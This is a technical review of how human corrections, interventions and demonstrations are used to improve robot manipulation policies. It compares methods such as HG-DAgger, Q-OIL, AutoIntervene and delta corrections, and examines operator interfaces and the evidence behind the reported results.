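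For the same budget, labels have the better performance bound if C is well below R/u, where R is the most reward an attempt can earn and u is again the most reward one wrong action can lose. If R is 100 and a mistake loses at most 5, labels have the advantage as long as each one costs much less than 20 steps of demonstration. If one mistake can lose all the reward, R/u is 1 and the advantage disappears. The result assumes that the expert is deterministic and that the policy can represent it exactly. In simulated walking and running tasks, labels matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states, but the experts were trained networks, not people.

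Li and Zhang also show why starting with demonstrations can help. In their example, a car drives along a cliff edge and sometimes slips onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area. The expert never visits the rest area, so demonstrations don't show how to leave it. A learner that relies on labels from the start keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned to drive along the edge. Demonstrations of the edge followed by a few labels at the rest area let the learner match the expert, with far less expert effort than either kind of data would require alone.

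### Live intervention against more demonstrations

Live intervention lets the operator see the effect of each command while still collecting data from the policy's own mistakes. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) compared it with extra demonstrations on seven tasks for a two-armed robot. The base policies, trained on 30 demonstrations per task, succeeded 30.9% of the time on average. Ten more demonstrations raised this to 56.0%. One round of interventions raised it to only 45.7%, but a second round brought it to 68.6%. Interventions finished ahead on four of the seven tasks and behind on three.

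Operators controlled the robot for an average of 180 seconds per task over the two rounds, compared with about 466 seconds for the ten demonstrations. These figures exclude time spent watching the robot. The two rounds drew on ten successful attempts per task, so if each attempt lasted as long as a new demonstration, an operator who watched throughout saved almost no time.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether new demonstrations or live corrections help more depends on the task. The researchers trained a large pretrained policy on 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, and also used HG-DAgger to add corrections from five attempts. The table gives success rates over 25 attempts.

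| Task | 10 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations plus corrections | 20 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 32% | 32% | 36% | 60% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 40% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 0% | 68% | 4% | 0% |

More demonstrations helped with the towel, while the corrections made no difference. In the drawer task, the policy with 30 demonstrations completed an average of 1.6 of the three stages but never all of them. The corrections apparently supplied something the demonstrations lacked. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so differences of about 10 points could easily be chance, but the drawer result is much too large for that.

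*Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) also favours an hour of corrections over an hour of new teleoperation, but corrections can make a policy worse. In *BEE* (2026), a policy trained to imitate operators' corrections performed worse than its base policy, which was trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations per task.

### Costs, and when to record new demonstrations

Labeling an attempt afterward takes little robot time, but the operator has to review the whole attempt, and reviewing a 40-second attempt at half speed takes at least 80 seconds. The robot also has to be allowed to fail, which may be unacceptable near people or fragile objects. Later labels may still take the least effort when the action is simple, such as steering, and an expert program can supply them.

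Live intervention ties up both a robot and an operator, which, as *HIL-UMI* (2026) points out, makes it hard to collect data at many sites at once. The useful work completed during collection partly offsets this. In *Mulligan* (2026), operators supervised 1,009 attempts at three real tasks and stepped in when the policy failed, and 98% of the attempts succeeded.

As the policy improves, an operator watching for failures waits longer to see one. Suppose an attempt and the reset after it take a minute. If the policy fails 70% of the time, the operator sees a failure about every 86 seconds, but if it fails 10% of the time, the average wait is ten minutes. In that time, an operator who already knows which starting positions cause trouble could record about ten demonstrations from them, though these would still miss the states that the policy reaches only after a mistake.

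New demonstrations take the operator's full attention throughout, but they don't always need a robot. With the recording equipment in *SuperSuit* (2026), an experienced operator working without a running robot collected 2.5 to 2.9 times as many demonstrations per hour as with a baseline teleoperation system.

New demonstrations are usually the better choice while the policy is still weak and improving quickly with more data. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026), the success rate of the pretrained policy Pi0 on one set of tasks rose from 1.5% with five demonstrations to 35.8% with 25 and 63.0% with 50. A policy that succeeds 1.5% of the time needs help almost everywhere, so a person correcting it live would end up demonstrating most of the task anyway, with interruptions.

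Adding demonstrations can keep improving a policy even after many hours of data. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours. Three rounds of corrections raised a separately trained policy from 58% to 93%, but the two gains are not directly comparable because the starting points differed.

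A practical order is to record demonstrations first, then add corrections where the policy keeps failing. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, did this with a two-handed robot, starting from 200 demonstrations for each of five tasks. Their operators rewound the robot by up to five seconds before taking over, so that the correction began before the mistake had grown. They could not use rewinding for rotating a marker within one hand, because rewinding the fingers doesn't put the marker back where it was, so for that task they skipped corrections and went straight from demonstrations to reinforcement learning.

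## When operators intervene, and how good their corrections are

HG-DAgger copies the operator's actions as if they were demonstrations, which makes sense only if people correct a robot about as well as they demonstrate. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) tested this assumption by recording how people intervene while a robot is learning.

Eight people with teleoperation experience each supervised a simulated arm on three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them. The participants watched two camera views on a screen and moved the gripper with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that turns small hand movements into motion. The policy was learning by reinforcement throughout, so its mistakes were probably cruder than those of a policy cloned from good demonstrations.

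### How a value function scores an action

To judge each action, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a reference policy for each task, along with two functions. V\*(s) estimates the reward that the reference policy would earn from state s onward. Q\*(s, a) estimates the reward if the robot first takes action a and then follows the reference policy.

The robot earns a reward only for finishing the task, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from success has a value V\* of 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, and a state 100 steps away has a value of 0.37. The logarithm of V\* to base γ therefore estimates the number of steps left.

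### People step in when progress stalls

In the human data, people tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed, where progress is V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}), the rise in value over the last k steps. The robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available action, when people stepped in as at other times. If a gripper keeps nudging a can without lifting it, for example, no single nudge is much worse than the best action, but after a while the person takes over. Earlier simulations of human helpers often assumed instead that people react to a single bad action.

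Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model that makes an intervention more likely when progress over the last nine steps falls below a threshold. On held-out data, the model flagged 61% of the interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were interventions, compared with 8.4% for random guesses at the observed rate. Stalled progress therefore helps predict when operators intervene, but it leaves most of the timing unexplained.

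The best-fitting threshold was −0.158, which corresponds to a drop in value from 0.60 to 0.44, or from about 51 steps away to about 81. The model therefore responds more to setbacks than to pauses. The study protocol may also explain part of the finding, because it had participants step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts when people will take over, trained on the states just before they did. On a marker-insertion task, it identified 17 of 36 takeovers in new data. In ten unassisted attempts, it activated every time, while a version trained on states from the corrections never did. Recordings that keep only the operator's corrections therefore lose most of the information about when help was needed.

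### Corrections score worse than demonstrations

For the quality of a correction, Teegavarapu and colleagues used the ratio

n(s, a) / n(s, a\*),

where n(s, a) is the number of steps to the goal after taking action a, as estimated from Q\*, and a\* is the reference policy's action. An action that leaves 30 steps to go where the reference action leaves 20 scores 1.5. The participants' corrections averaged 3.16 and human demonstrations averaged 1.91. Corrections scored worse than demonstrations for every participant.

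The researchers also measured how far each whole intervention moved the robot toward the goal. A score of 1 means the number of remaining steps fell by one for each step taken, which is the reference policy's pace. Of the interventions, 83.0% were slower than that, and 30.1% left the robot further from the goal than when the person took over. The person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, so the corrections helped on balance but were often no better than the robot's own actions.

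All these scores depend on the reference policy, which scores 1.00 by construction. If that policy always grasps a can from the left, it has little experience of states where the gripper approaches from the right, and its value estimates there may be inaccurate. A sound grasp from the right could then score as a mistake. People also tend to move slowly near an object, and this caution counts as lost time in the ratio.

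The averages look too high to take literally. Q\*(s, a) assumes the reference policy takes over after a single action, and one small movement rarely triples the remaining time unless the goal is a step or two away or the robot drops something. Some of the 3.16 is probably error in the learned value function. That error may be larger for corrections than for demonstrations, since corrections start in unusual states. The share of interventions that went backwards is more convincing because it covers whole movements, but it relies on the same value estimates.

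*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 human demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot. The demonstrators' actions agreed closely when picking up the knot but varied much more in states that required high precision. Policies often need help in those states, so corrections may be least consistent there.

### People often follow a different solution

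By the end of training, the policy's preferred actions had values at least as high as the actions people gave in the same states. The policy and the people both succeeded in about 70% to 80% of attempts, so Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different ways of doing the task, such as grasping from the left or the right. An operator who hasn't seen what the policy usually does may well correct it toward a different route, and cloning then has to fit both routes.

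The value gap alone doesn't establish this interpretation. Clumsy versions of the same solution would also have lower values. The reference policy and the final policy both learned by reinforcement learning, so they may share preferences that people don't have. Grouping the corrections by route would have tested the interpretation more directly.

### A bonus for intervention steps

The researchers' own method, Q-OIL, uses corrections as hints about where to explore. The policy learns mainly from whether its attempts succeed, and it receives a small bonus b for each step a person controlled. The bonus makes the policy more likely to try what the person did, but it can still switch to another approach if that earns more reward.

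Simply adding a bonus to the reward for each step of human correction would backfire. In reinforcement learning, a function called a critic estimates the value of each action, partly from the value of the state that follows. Suppose the policy knocks over a can and a person spends 20 steps putting it right. With a bonus of b = 0.025 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bonuses are worth about 0.46 at the moment of takeover. A single critic would credit nearly all of that to the action that knocked over the can. Success 100 steps away is worth only 0.37, so the policy could learn to make mistakes in order to get help.

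Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics toward different targets:

- task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and b is zero unless a person was in control. The policy learns from the optimistic critic, but both targets use the task critic, which is trained without the bonus, to estimate future reward. The bonus therefore adds 0.025 for each correcting action and nothing for the action that knocked over the can.

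In a toy problem on a 20 × 20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus over every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, it reached the goal. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

The policy also imitates the corrections directly, but with a weight of only 0.1. As people intervene less often, steps with a bonus make up a smaller share of the stored data, so the bonus has less effect. Unlike ordinary behaviour cloning, the method needs a reliable signal of success.

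### Q-OIL against other methods

Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger learned something useful but performed worse, which the researchers attributed to its reliance on imitating imperfect corrections. Two other reinforcement learning methods failed to learn within the same number of steps.

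With a single operator on a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates on three tasks were 10% to 50% higher than the baselines', and it took almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also added it to a large pretrained policy for two-armed robots. They left that policy unchanged and trained a small second policy, called a residual policy, whose output is added to that of the first. The baseline, BC+RL, combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections but had no bonus.

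| Task | Success with BC+RL | Success with Q-OIL | Steps under human control, BC+RL | Steps under human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle result comes from 30 test attempts and is too large to be explained by chance in testing, though another training run might have turned out differently. The coffee result comes from only ten attempts per method and could be due to chance.

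One experiment simulated helpers using policies of four quality levels. The worst succeeded 42–58% of the time and the best 100%. With perfect helpers, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger, which uses plain imitation, was competitive. It fell further behind as the helpers got worse. A team with skilled, consistent operators may therefore gain little from replacing plain imitation.

### An earlier test with an inconsistent expert

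Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, had already looked for information in the timing of interventions. Their method, EIL, assumes that an expert who leaves the robot alone considers its behaviour good enough. It learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action, with low costs for good actions, and a threshold B between acceptable and bad:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for steps that the expert let pass
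- Q(s, a) > B for the last steps before a takeover
- Q(s, a_E) < Q(s, a′) for the expert's action a_E and every alternative a′

Spencer and colleagues trained a small real car to take a sharp corner, treating the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 223 steps of human driving and EIL after 311, but the HG-DAgger car weaved. Its jerkiness was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. They attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger's data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. Each method started with one full demonstration, so recoveries would make up a smaller share of the data for a policy that started with hundreds.

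In a simulated version, the expert was a program with an adjustable threshold for intervening. Intervening too readily kept the car out of varied situations it could have learned from, while waiting too long gave it too little to learn from.

Spencer and colleagues also tested an inconsistent expert in a racing game played from images. The expert was a neural network that both steered and decided when to take over, and it often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first but then plateaued. The researchers attribute the plateau to the expert's inconsistency and suggest that a novice human might have a similar effect.

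No people supplied corrections in the racing game, and the researchers didn't compare the network with a consistent expert there, so other causes remain possible. The explanation is plausible for EIL in particular, because a takeover at the wrong moment makes EIL treat good driving as bad.

### Returning control when the situation is familiar

If people time their interventions inconsistently, software can decide when to intervene. AutoIntervene, a system by Tang and Zhi, keeps a memory of all the policy's training data. It measures how closely the policy's camera images match stored ones, and how far the policy's planned movement is from what the robot or a person did in those matching situations.

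The system sets its limits using six successful demonstrations kept out of training. It hands control to the operator when, at two checks in a row, either the image match or the error in the planned movement is worse than 95% of the readings from those demonstrations. The policy keeps planning while the operator is in control, and it gets control back once both measures are clear of the worst 30% of readings at two checks in a row. This stricter limit stops control from switching back and forth.

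When the policy is in control, the system searches only the part of its memory from nearby stages of the task, since similar images can call for different movements at different stages. When the operator takes over, it searches the whole memory, because the operator may have finished part of the task.

In Tang and Zhi's comparison of interventions with extra demonstrations, operators switched control by hand. Automatic switching raised the average success rate after two rounds from 68.6% to 80.0% and cut the operators' time in control from 180 to 123 seconds per task. Both results were better than those from extra demonstrations. Automatic switching did better than manual switching on five of the seven tasks and worse by one attempt in 25 on each of the other two.

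Tang and Zhi think the gain comes from returning control to the policy sooner. An operator who keeps control after the recovery adds examples of states the policy already handles, which dilute the useful ones. But they automated both the takeover and the return, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

They also tested the switching by moving a box 5 cm so that the robot missed its lid. In ten attempts, AutoIntervene called the operator after every failed grasp and returned control correctly every time. It interrupted none of ten undisturbed attempts, while two earlier systems interrupted eight and nine of the ten. The test covered only one movement and one kind of disturbance, so the perfect score may not carry over to other tasks.

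### Ignoring normal changes of phase

A monitor can also misclassify a normal change of movement as uncertainty. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that pushes a cube along a shelf in five phases: approach, entry, push, withdrawal and return. The policy has a separate component for each phase and blends the components' outputs with weights that sum to 1. When the weights are spread out, their entropy is high, which might mean that the policy is uncertain.

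Entropy doesn't depend on which components share the weight. If the approach and entry components each have a weight of 0.475 and the other three share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.567 on a scale from 0 to 1. This split is normal as the robot moves from approach to entry. The entropy is the same if the approach and return components have 0.475 each and the other three share the rest equally, but then the robot is mixing the start of the task with its end.

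MoE-DAgger therefore ignores high entropy during an orderly change to the next phase. It stops the robot if high entropy persists outside such a change, if the change takes more than 1.5 seconds, or if the weights keep favouring an earlier phase. A person then finishes the task.

Each method received about the same amount of human control time, roughly 115 seconds on the lower shelf and 128 on the upper one. Each resulting policy then had 50 test attempts per shelf.

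| Source of the added data | Success, lower shelf | Success, upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 48% |
| Extra full demonstrations | 58% | 46% |
| Takeovers timed by the operator | 72% | 68% |
| Takeovers triggered by entropy alone | 62% | 52% |
| Takeovers triggered by disagreement between successive action chunks | 82% | 72% |
| MoE-DAgger | 84% | 78% |

Entropy alone was a worse trigger than the operator's judgement. On recorded attempts, it triggered a request for help every time, usually near the first change of phase, when nothing had gone wrong. MoE-DAgger did better than the operator, but even with both shelves pooled, the gap of 11 points is only about 1.8 standard errors. Disagreement between action chunks did nearly as well and doesn't require anyone to label phases by hand. Heo and colleagues also collected only one set of corrections for each method, so part of any difference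 between methods may come from the particular corrections collected.

In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, what corrective action to take, and when to return control, with human takeover as a fallback.

### Showing operators what the policy will do next

Operators can time their takeovers better if they know what the policy is about to do. Jiang and colleagues gave operators a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the workspace, 1.5 seconds ahead. The operator takes over when the path looks wrong and returns control when the newly planned path looks right.

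With five correction attempts per condition, a diffusion policy averaged 70.3% success with this system, compared with 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For a large pretrained policy, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. The training method also differed, so the preview can't account for all of the improvement. In a separate comparison, policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on corrections that came after the error.

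### Instructions for operators

Before they start, operators should agree on one strategy for each task that is specific enough to check, such as "bring the mug in from the left and turn the handle before contact". The evidence for this is indirect. Gandhi and colleagues measured large losses after mixing data from operators with different habits, but the data were whole demonstrations, so we are inferring that a shared strategy would prevent similar losses with corrections.

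Before making corrections, each operator should watch several unassisted attempts and note how the policy usually does the task. The agreed strategy should follow that approach unless it causes the failures. This is also an inference, based on the different solutions that Teegavarapu and colleagues describe and on Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training a network on answers close to its existing ones causes less forgetting. Jiang and colleagues tested previews as an aid to timing, not to matching the policy's strategy.

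Operators also need a rule for when to take over and another for when to hand back control. For the mug, they might take over when a collision is imminent or the mug has made no progress for three seconds, and hand back control once the mug is in a position from which the policy usually succeeds. Experiments support consistent triggers when software applies them, but no one has tested whether people can follow a spoken rule as reliably. How long to wait before taking over depends on what the policy still needs to learn. Early takeovers keep unnecessary recoveries out of the data, but a policy that can't recover at all needs some recovery examples.

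Finally, operators should discard corrections from attempts that end in failure, as is common practice. Tang and Zhi kept interventions only from successful attempts, Heo and colleagues left rejected attempts out of training, and *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes the same kind of filter. Neither Tang and Zhi nor Heo and colleagues tested how much the filtering helped.

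The rule also discards a good correction at the rack if the robot later drops the mug, and it keeps a clumsy one if the attempt succeeds anyway. As soon as an attempt ends, operators could mark any corrections they regret, while they still remember what they meant to do. This might reduce the second problem, but it is also untested.

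## Connecting the operator to a running policy

An operator who steps in at the right moment and follows the agreed strategy can still add bad data, because control passes to them while the robot is moving or pressing on something. Whatever the robot does during the handover is recorded as part of the correction, even if the operator didn't intend it. The amount of unintended motion recorded depends largely on the equipment.

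### What goes wrong at a take-over

When the operator takes over, their controls may not match the robot's pose. Suppose the robot is holding a mug while the operator's gloved hand is open. If the system immediately copies the operator's hand pose, the robot drops the mug, and the data then contain a command to let go at a point where the robot should have held on.

A take-over can also change how hard the robot presses. Many robots that work in contact with objects use a controller that behaves like a spring:

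F = K(x_d − x),

where F is the force, K the stiffness, x_d the commanded position and x the actual one. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a robot that presses a book against a wall with 10 newtons has a commanded position 1 cm inside the wall. If the operator's first command matches the robot's actual position, the difference drops to zero and the robot stops pressing. The book may then fall, even though the operator has not moved the arm.

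People also need time to respond. If an arm is moving at 10 cm per second and the operator takes 0.3 seconds to start steering, the arm either coasts for 3 cm or stops. At 30 frames per second, that delay adds about nine frames with no deliberate correction. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou et al., 2025) adds that operators using a joystick or SpaceMouse go through a short adjustment period, because the device's movements don't line up with the robot's and its commands arrive late.

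The recording can also miss what made a correction work. If a person pushes the robot's hand down onto a part, a log of positions records where the hand went but not how hard the person pushed. A robot that later repeats the same positions without the person pushing may barely press on the part.

Action chunks can spread these errors. When Ai and colleagues trained their diffusion policies, they kept every chunk that started during a correction, and such a chunk can continue after the operator lets go. The policy then learns the end of the correction and whatever happened at the switch as one continuous movement.

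### Controls that start from the robot's pose

One remedy is to keep the operator's controls in the same pose as the robot. In Ai and colleagues' system, motors move the replica arm to the policy's joint targets while the policy runs, so an operator who grips it starts from about where the robot is. The touch sensor has different thresholds for touch and release, and control returns to the policy only after a short delay, so a momentary loosening of the grip doesn't restart the policy. On the two-armed mobile robot, one touch transfers control of the arms, torso, wheels and grippers together, so the policy can't drive the base away while the operator is steering an arm.

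The parts for one such set of controls cost about $1,260. The study compares training methods and amounts of data, not interfaces, so it doesn't show how much the motors contributed to the results.

A motorised replica of a robot hand with about 20 joints would be a kind of exoskeleton, which needs specialised hardware and calibration. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) instead uses ordinary motion-capture gloves and changes how the robot interprets their signals. The robot has two arms and two hands, with 56 joints in total. The operator wears the gloves while a virtual-reality system tracks their wrists, and presses a foot pedal to start an intervention.

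Suppose the robot's thumb and index finger are 3 cm apart around a small part, while the operator's are 8 cm apart. An absolute mapping would open the robot's fingers by 5 cm when the operator takes over. Li and colleagues' relative mapping stores both hand poses when the intervention starts and copies only the operator's movement from then on. If the operator keeps still, so does the robot's hand. If the operator closes their fingers by 1 cm, the robot's gap narrows from 3 cm to about 2 cm.

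The mapping follows fingertip positions. At each step, an optimiser finds the joint angles that most closely reproduce the operator's change. It also brings the thumb and fingertip together when the operator pinches, keeps parts of the hand from colliding, and limits sudden movements.

For the arms, the system measures how far the operator's wrist has moved over the last 0.04 seconds, smooths the resulting speed, and adds a small displacement to the policy's target. This displacement fades to zero when the wrist stops, so the operator doesn't have to return to a neutral position. Operators can take over fully or use a shared mode called copilot, in which the policy remains the main controller.

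| Measure | Direct switch to teleoperation | Relative mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in hand command, holding a bread clip | 0.0438 | 0.000068 |
| Jump in hand command, holding a drill | 0.0275 | 0.000265 |
| Grasp retries in ten trials of placing parts | 8 | 1 |
| Average time to place the parts | 52.9 s | 42.8 s |
| Trials in which the robot pressed the drill's trigger | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Li and colleagues report that the relative mapping reduced jitter at take-over by 99.8% for the bread clip and 99.0% for the drill. A large reduction is unsurprising, since the mapping commands no movement if the operator's hand is still. More importantly, the relative mapping kept a stable grasp in nearly all of the 30 take-overs per task, while direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger.

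The reported 87.5% reduction in grasp failures is a drop from eight retries to one, over ten trials shared between two operators. The operators were already in control when these trials began, so the result reflects how well people handle objects with the relative mapping, not how well they take over. The mapping was slightly worse for pressing the drill's trigger. Operators had no touch feedback and sometimes needed a moment to adjust to the changed finger mapping.

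Li and colleagues then trained policies on the corrections. The base policy had learned from 20 hours of teleoperation across three long tasks, and each new policy trained on one more hour of data mixed with the original data. Over ten attempts per task, with partial credit for completed stages, the policies trained on corrections scored 19% higher on average than one trained on an extra hour of teleoperation.

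That comparison is between corrections and ordinary demonstrations. All the corrections came through the new interface, so the experiment doesn't show whether smooth take-overs lead to better policies than abrupt ones. Corrections made in the copilot mode generally led to better policies than full take-overs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the robot staying closer to the states it reaches by itself.

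### Rewinding, aligning and blending

For marker handling with a two-handed robot, Zhu and colleagues kept the absolute mapping so that a hand command means the same thing in demonstrations, corrections and the policy's output. They instead reduced the mismatch before and during the take-over. After the operator rewinds the robot to before the mistake, a screen shows the operator's hand pose next to the robot's, and the operator matches the two before taking control.

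For the next two seconds, the hand command moves gradually from the last one before the take-over to the operator's:

q(s) = (1 − s/2)·q_hold + (s/2)·q_operator.

Here, s is the time in seconds since the take-over, q_hold is the last command before it, and q_operator is the operator's current command. If q_hold is 60° for a finger joint and q_operator is 50°, the robot receives a command of 55° after one second.

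The dataset records the operator's 50° throughout, not the blended command. The blend protects the grasp, but the quality of the data depends on how well the operator aligned their hand. If a finger were badly aligned at 10°, the robot would still move smoothly, but the dataset would contain about 60 frames commanding a nearly open hand. Recording the blended command would match what the robot did, but would teach the policy a slow change of pose that nobody intended.

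Zhu and colleagues estimate that collecting 100 corrections this way took 3.9 hours, including resets and monitoring, compared with 2.0 hours for 100 demonstrations. With equal numbers of episodes, corrections gave higher success rates than demonstrations on all four tasks that allowed rewinding, though an operator could have recorded about twice as many demonstrations in the same working time. Passing the marker between hands improved the most, from 10% to 65% after 50 corrections and to 70% after another 50. The study didn't compare this procedure with abrupt take-overs, so it's unclear how much the rewinding, alignment and blending each helped.

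### Pushing on the arm while the policy runs

Xu and colleagues avoided the switch by using delta corrections. They attached a handle near the robot's tool, and the operator pushes on it while the policy keeps running. The robot uses admittance control, which measures the force on the arm and lets the arm give way in proportion. At a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, a steady push of 5 newtons moves the arm about 5 mm from the policy's path. When the operator eases off, the arm moves back toward that path.

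The operator can feel through the handle the motion the policy is commanding, and larger corrections take more effort. Both make it easier to correct gently. A key on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends, and the system records the policy's original command, the operator's adjustment and the force sensor readings.

Xu and colleagues left the base policy unchanged and trained a residual policy on these adjustments. The base policy runs once a second and plans 32 poses, spaced 0.1 seconds apart, from camera images and the robot's position. The residual policy runs 50 times a second and also receives recent force readings, so it can react to an unexpected contact long before the base policy makes a new plan. It outputs the next five adjustments, covering 0.1 seconds, and a target contact force. The controller uses this target force to determine how hard to press once the person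 is no longer there.

### What the comparisons found

The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, a robot slides fork-like fingers under one or two books lying on a shelf, tilts the books up and pushes them against the wall until they stand. In the other, it fits a thin belt around two pulleys. The researchers trained each base policy on 150 demonstrations. The book policy often inserted the fingers too high or withdrew them before the books were stable, and the belt policy often held the belt at the wrong height.

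From the same base policy, the researchers collected 50 episodes with each of three methods: delta corrections, take-over corrections, and new demonstrations from starting positions where the policy had failed. They tested each combination of data and training method in 20 attempts per task.

| Data | Training method | Flipping books | Fitting the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | Base policy | 40% | 20% |
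| Delta corrections | Residual policy with force | 100% | 70% |
| Take-over corrections | Residual policy with force | 55% | 40% |
| Average of the three kinds | Retraining on old and new data | 38% | 25% |
| Average of the three kinds | Fine-tuning on new data only | 10% | 5% |

The full method improved success by 60 percentage points on the books and 50 on the belt. Delta corrections did better than take-over corrections with the same kind of residual policy, by 45 points on the books and 30 on the belt. The policies trained on take-overs sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as withdrawing the fingers too early or pulling hard on the belt above the second pulley, but they still did better than the base policy.

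Retraining from scratch changed little, with one fewer success with the books and three more with the belt over 60 attempts. Xu and colleagues think the 150 original demonstrations outweighed the 50 new episodes. Fine-tuning on the new data alone left the policies 30 and 15 points below the base policy. Their movements were unstable and soon took the robot into unfamiliar states. Forgetting may have contributed, since nothing in the new data reinforced the old behaviour.

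Part of the residual policy's advantage comes from the force sensor, which the retrained and fine-tuned policies did not use. The best method without force reached 55% on the books and 50% on the belt. On the books, a residual policy with no force input or output reached the final push in 70% of attempts but finished only 35%, while the version with force finished every attempt. This difference does not affect the comparison between delta and take-over corrections, because both residual policies had force information.

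### How far to trust the advantage of delta corrections

On the belt task, delta corrections led to 14 successes in 20 attempts and take-overs led to eight. The gap is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Across both tasks, the counts are 34 and 19 out of 40, a difference that chance in testing is unlikely to explain. But each method had only one set of corrections per task, so some of the difference could come from how well the operator happened to perform when recording each set. Both tasks also depend heavily on contact force, which take-overs are especially likely to disturb, so the advantage of delta corrections may be smaller when the robot moves through open space.

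Xu and colleagues built their take-over baseline on the same handle. When the operator took over, the system cleared the policy's pending commands and set the stiffness to zero. The arm went slack in the operator's hand and lost any force it had been applying through the controller's spring. This is a fairly harsh take-over, and a replica arm that follows the robot, or a gradual blend, might lose less. But holding the arm directly spares the operator the lag and misaligned controls of teleoperation.

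Li and colleagues' comparison of copilot and full take-over is a useful check because both modes avoid the initial jump. The smaller adjustments generally did better there too, but with only ten attempts per task.

Another weakness is that the best design differed between tasks. The residual policy can receive the base policy's planned action as an input or do without it:

| Task | With the base action | Without it |
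|---|---|---|
| Flipping books | 100% | 75% |
| Fitting the belt | 25% | 70% |

Xu and colleagues report the better version for each task. Choosing the other version for the belt task would have given 25%, barely above the base policy's 20%. If the other training methods were not also given the better of two versions for each task, the main comparison is somewhat biased towards the residual policy.

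The base policy must already be fairly competent. Xu and colleagues recommend waiting until it succeeds in at least 10% to 20% of attempts. If the robot almost never gets the belt onto the first pulley, an operator making small adjustments will rarely get to correct how it handles the second. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained residual policies by reinforcement learning. Those policies improved little when the base policy's success rate was below about 20%, and improved consistently when it was above about 50%.

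The residual policy also predicts a single adjustment for each situation, so it can average the corrections of operators who disagree about which side of an obstacle to pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with tasks that have several distinct solutions, and suggest a generative residual policy for such tasks.

### Teaching the residual policy when to do nothing

Freezing the base policy does not rule out drift, because the robot carries out the sum of the base and residual policies. If the residual policy trains only on moments when the operator lifted the belt by 3 mm, it may also add 3 mm where the base policy's height was already right, and the robot then drifts from the base policy by that amount.

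For the books, Xu and colleagues kept the parts of each episode in which the operator made no correction and labelled them with an adjustment of zero. For the belt, in 15 of the 50 episodes, the operator held the handle and marked the entire episode as a correction, even where the adjustment was tiny or zero. They found that zero labels worked better when the base policy was fairly reliable, and that fully marked episodes worked better when it was not.

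A possible reason is that the policy can be wrong even when the operator doesn't correct it. With a weak policy, the operator may be watching a mistake develop and not yet have acted. Labeling those states with zero correction would train the residual policy to leave them uncorrected. An operator who marks the whole episode confirms that the small adjustments are deliberate.

The sampling experiment on the book task fits this explanation. Xu and colleagues drew some training frames four times as often as the rest. This worked best with frames from a short period just after each correction began, which show most directly how to respond to the error. Including frames from just before the correction lowered the success rate, since those mostly show the policy going wrong.

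The frames after a take-over contain the most useful part of the correction, but if the switch is abrupt, they also contain most of the unintended motion. Deleting the first half-second of every correction would remove both, which is a good reason to fix the interface before cleaning the data.

### One batch of corrections or several

Xu and colleagues also compared training the residual policy once, on all 50 episodes, with starting from 20 episodes and updating it after each of three further batches of ten. With batch updates, the operator had to make large corrections as the rounds went on. The final policy failed every test by inserting its fingers too high, while the policy trained once succeeded every time.

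If drift causes more drift, we would expect large corrections in later rounds, but the researchers didn't report the sizes of the corrections and studied only one task. Their explanation is catastrophic forgetting, caused by training on data whose distribution keeps changing.

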